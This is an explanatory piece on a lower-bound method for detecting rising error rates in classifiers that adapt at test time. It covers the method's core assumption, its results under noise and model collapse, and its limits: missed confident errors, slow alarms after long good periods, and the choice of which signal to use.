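A classifier's error rate equals the share of inputs flagged as likely errors, minus the share flagged but classified correctly, plus the share misclassified but not flagged. Only the first share can be measured without labels. Schirmer and colleagues replace the second with its value on old labelled data and drop the third, which gives a lower bound on the error rate. If 30% of new inputs are flagged, and 6% of the old inputs were flagged but classified correctly, the error rate on the new inputs is at least 24%. This bound holds as long as the share of inputs flagged but classified correctly has not grown by more than the share of new inputs that are misclassified but not flagged.

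In most of their tests, this assumption held after a short initial period. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the method raised no alarm on ordinary photographs or on satellite images on which the error rate rose only slightly. On photographs with severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method they tried. It also detected a collapse that they caused by running Tent with a very high learning rate.

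It is surprising that a method based on confidence detects the collapse, but its use of labelled old data probably explains why. After each update, the method in effect audits the current classifier by testing it on 1,000 labelled images from before deployment, and uses the results to choose a new confidence threshold. A collapsed classifier gets almost all of these images wrong, so the best threshold flags nearly everything.

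Old examples work here because noise doesn't change what a photograph shows. If a fraud detector is locked into an outdated definition of fraud, it will do well on old labelled payments, so the method will set a threshold that flags few predictions and misses the classifier's confident mistakes. These missed errors don't violate the assumption, because they only lower the bound. The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the method will detect a problem.

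The alarm is also slow to respond after a long good period because it uses an average since deployment. If a classifier has an error rate of 5% for 10,000 inputs and then 50%, its average takes another 1,250 inputs to reach 10%, even if every label is available. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest accepting more false alarms to speed up detection.

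Confidence was also a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the alarm did not go off under severe shifts. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class average worked better. An operator needs to know where the classifier is wrong to tell which signal suits a new stream. That requires labels from the current stream, as does checking the method's assumption.
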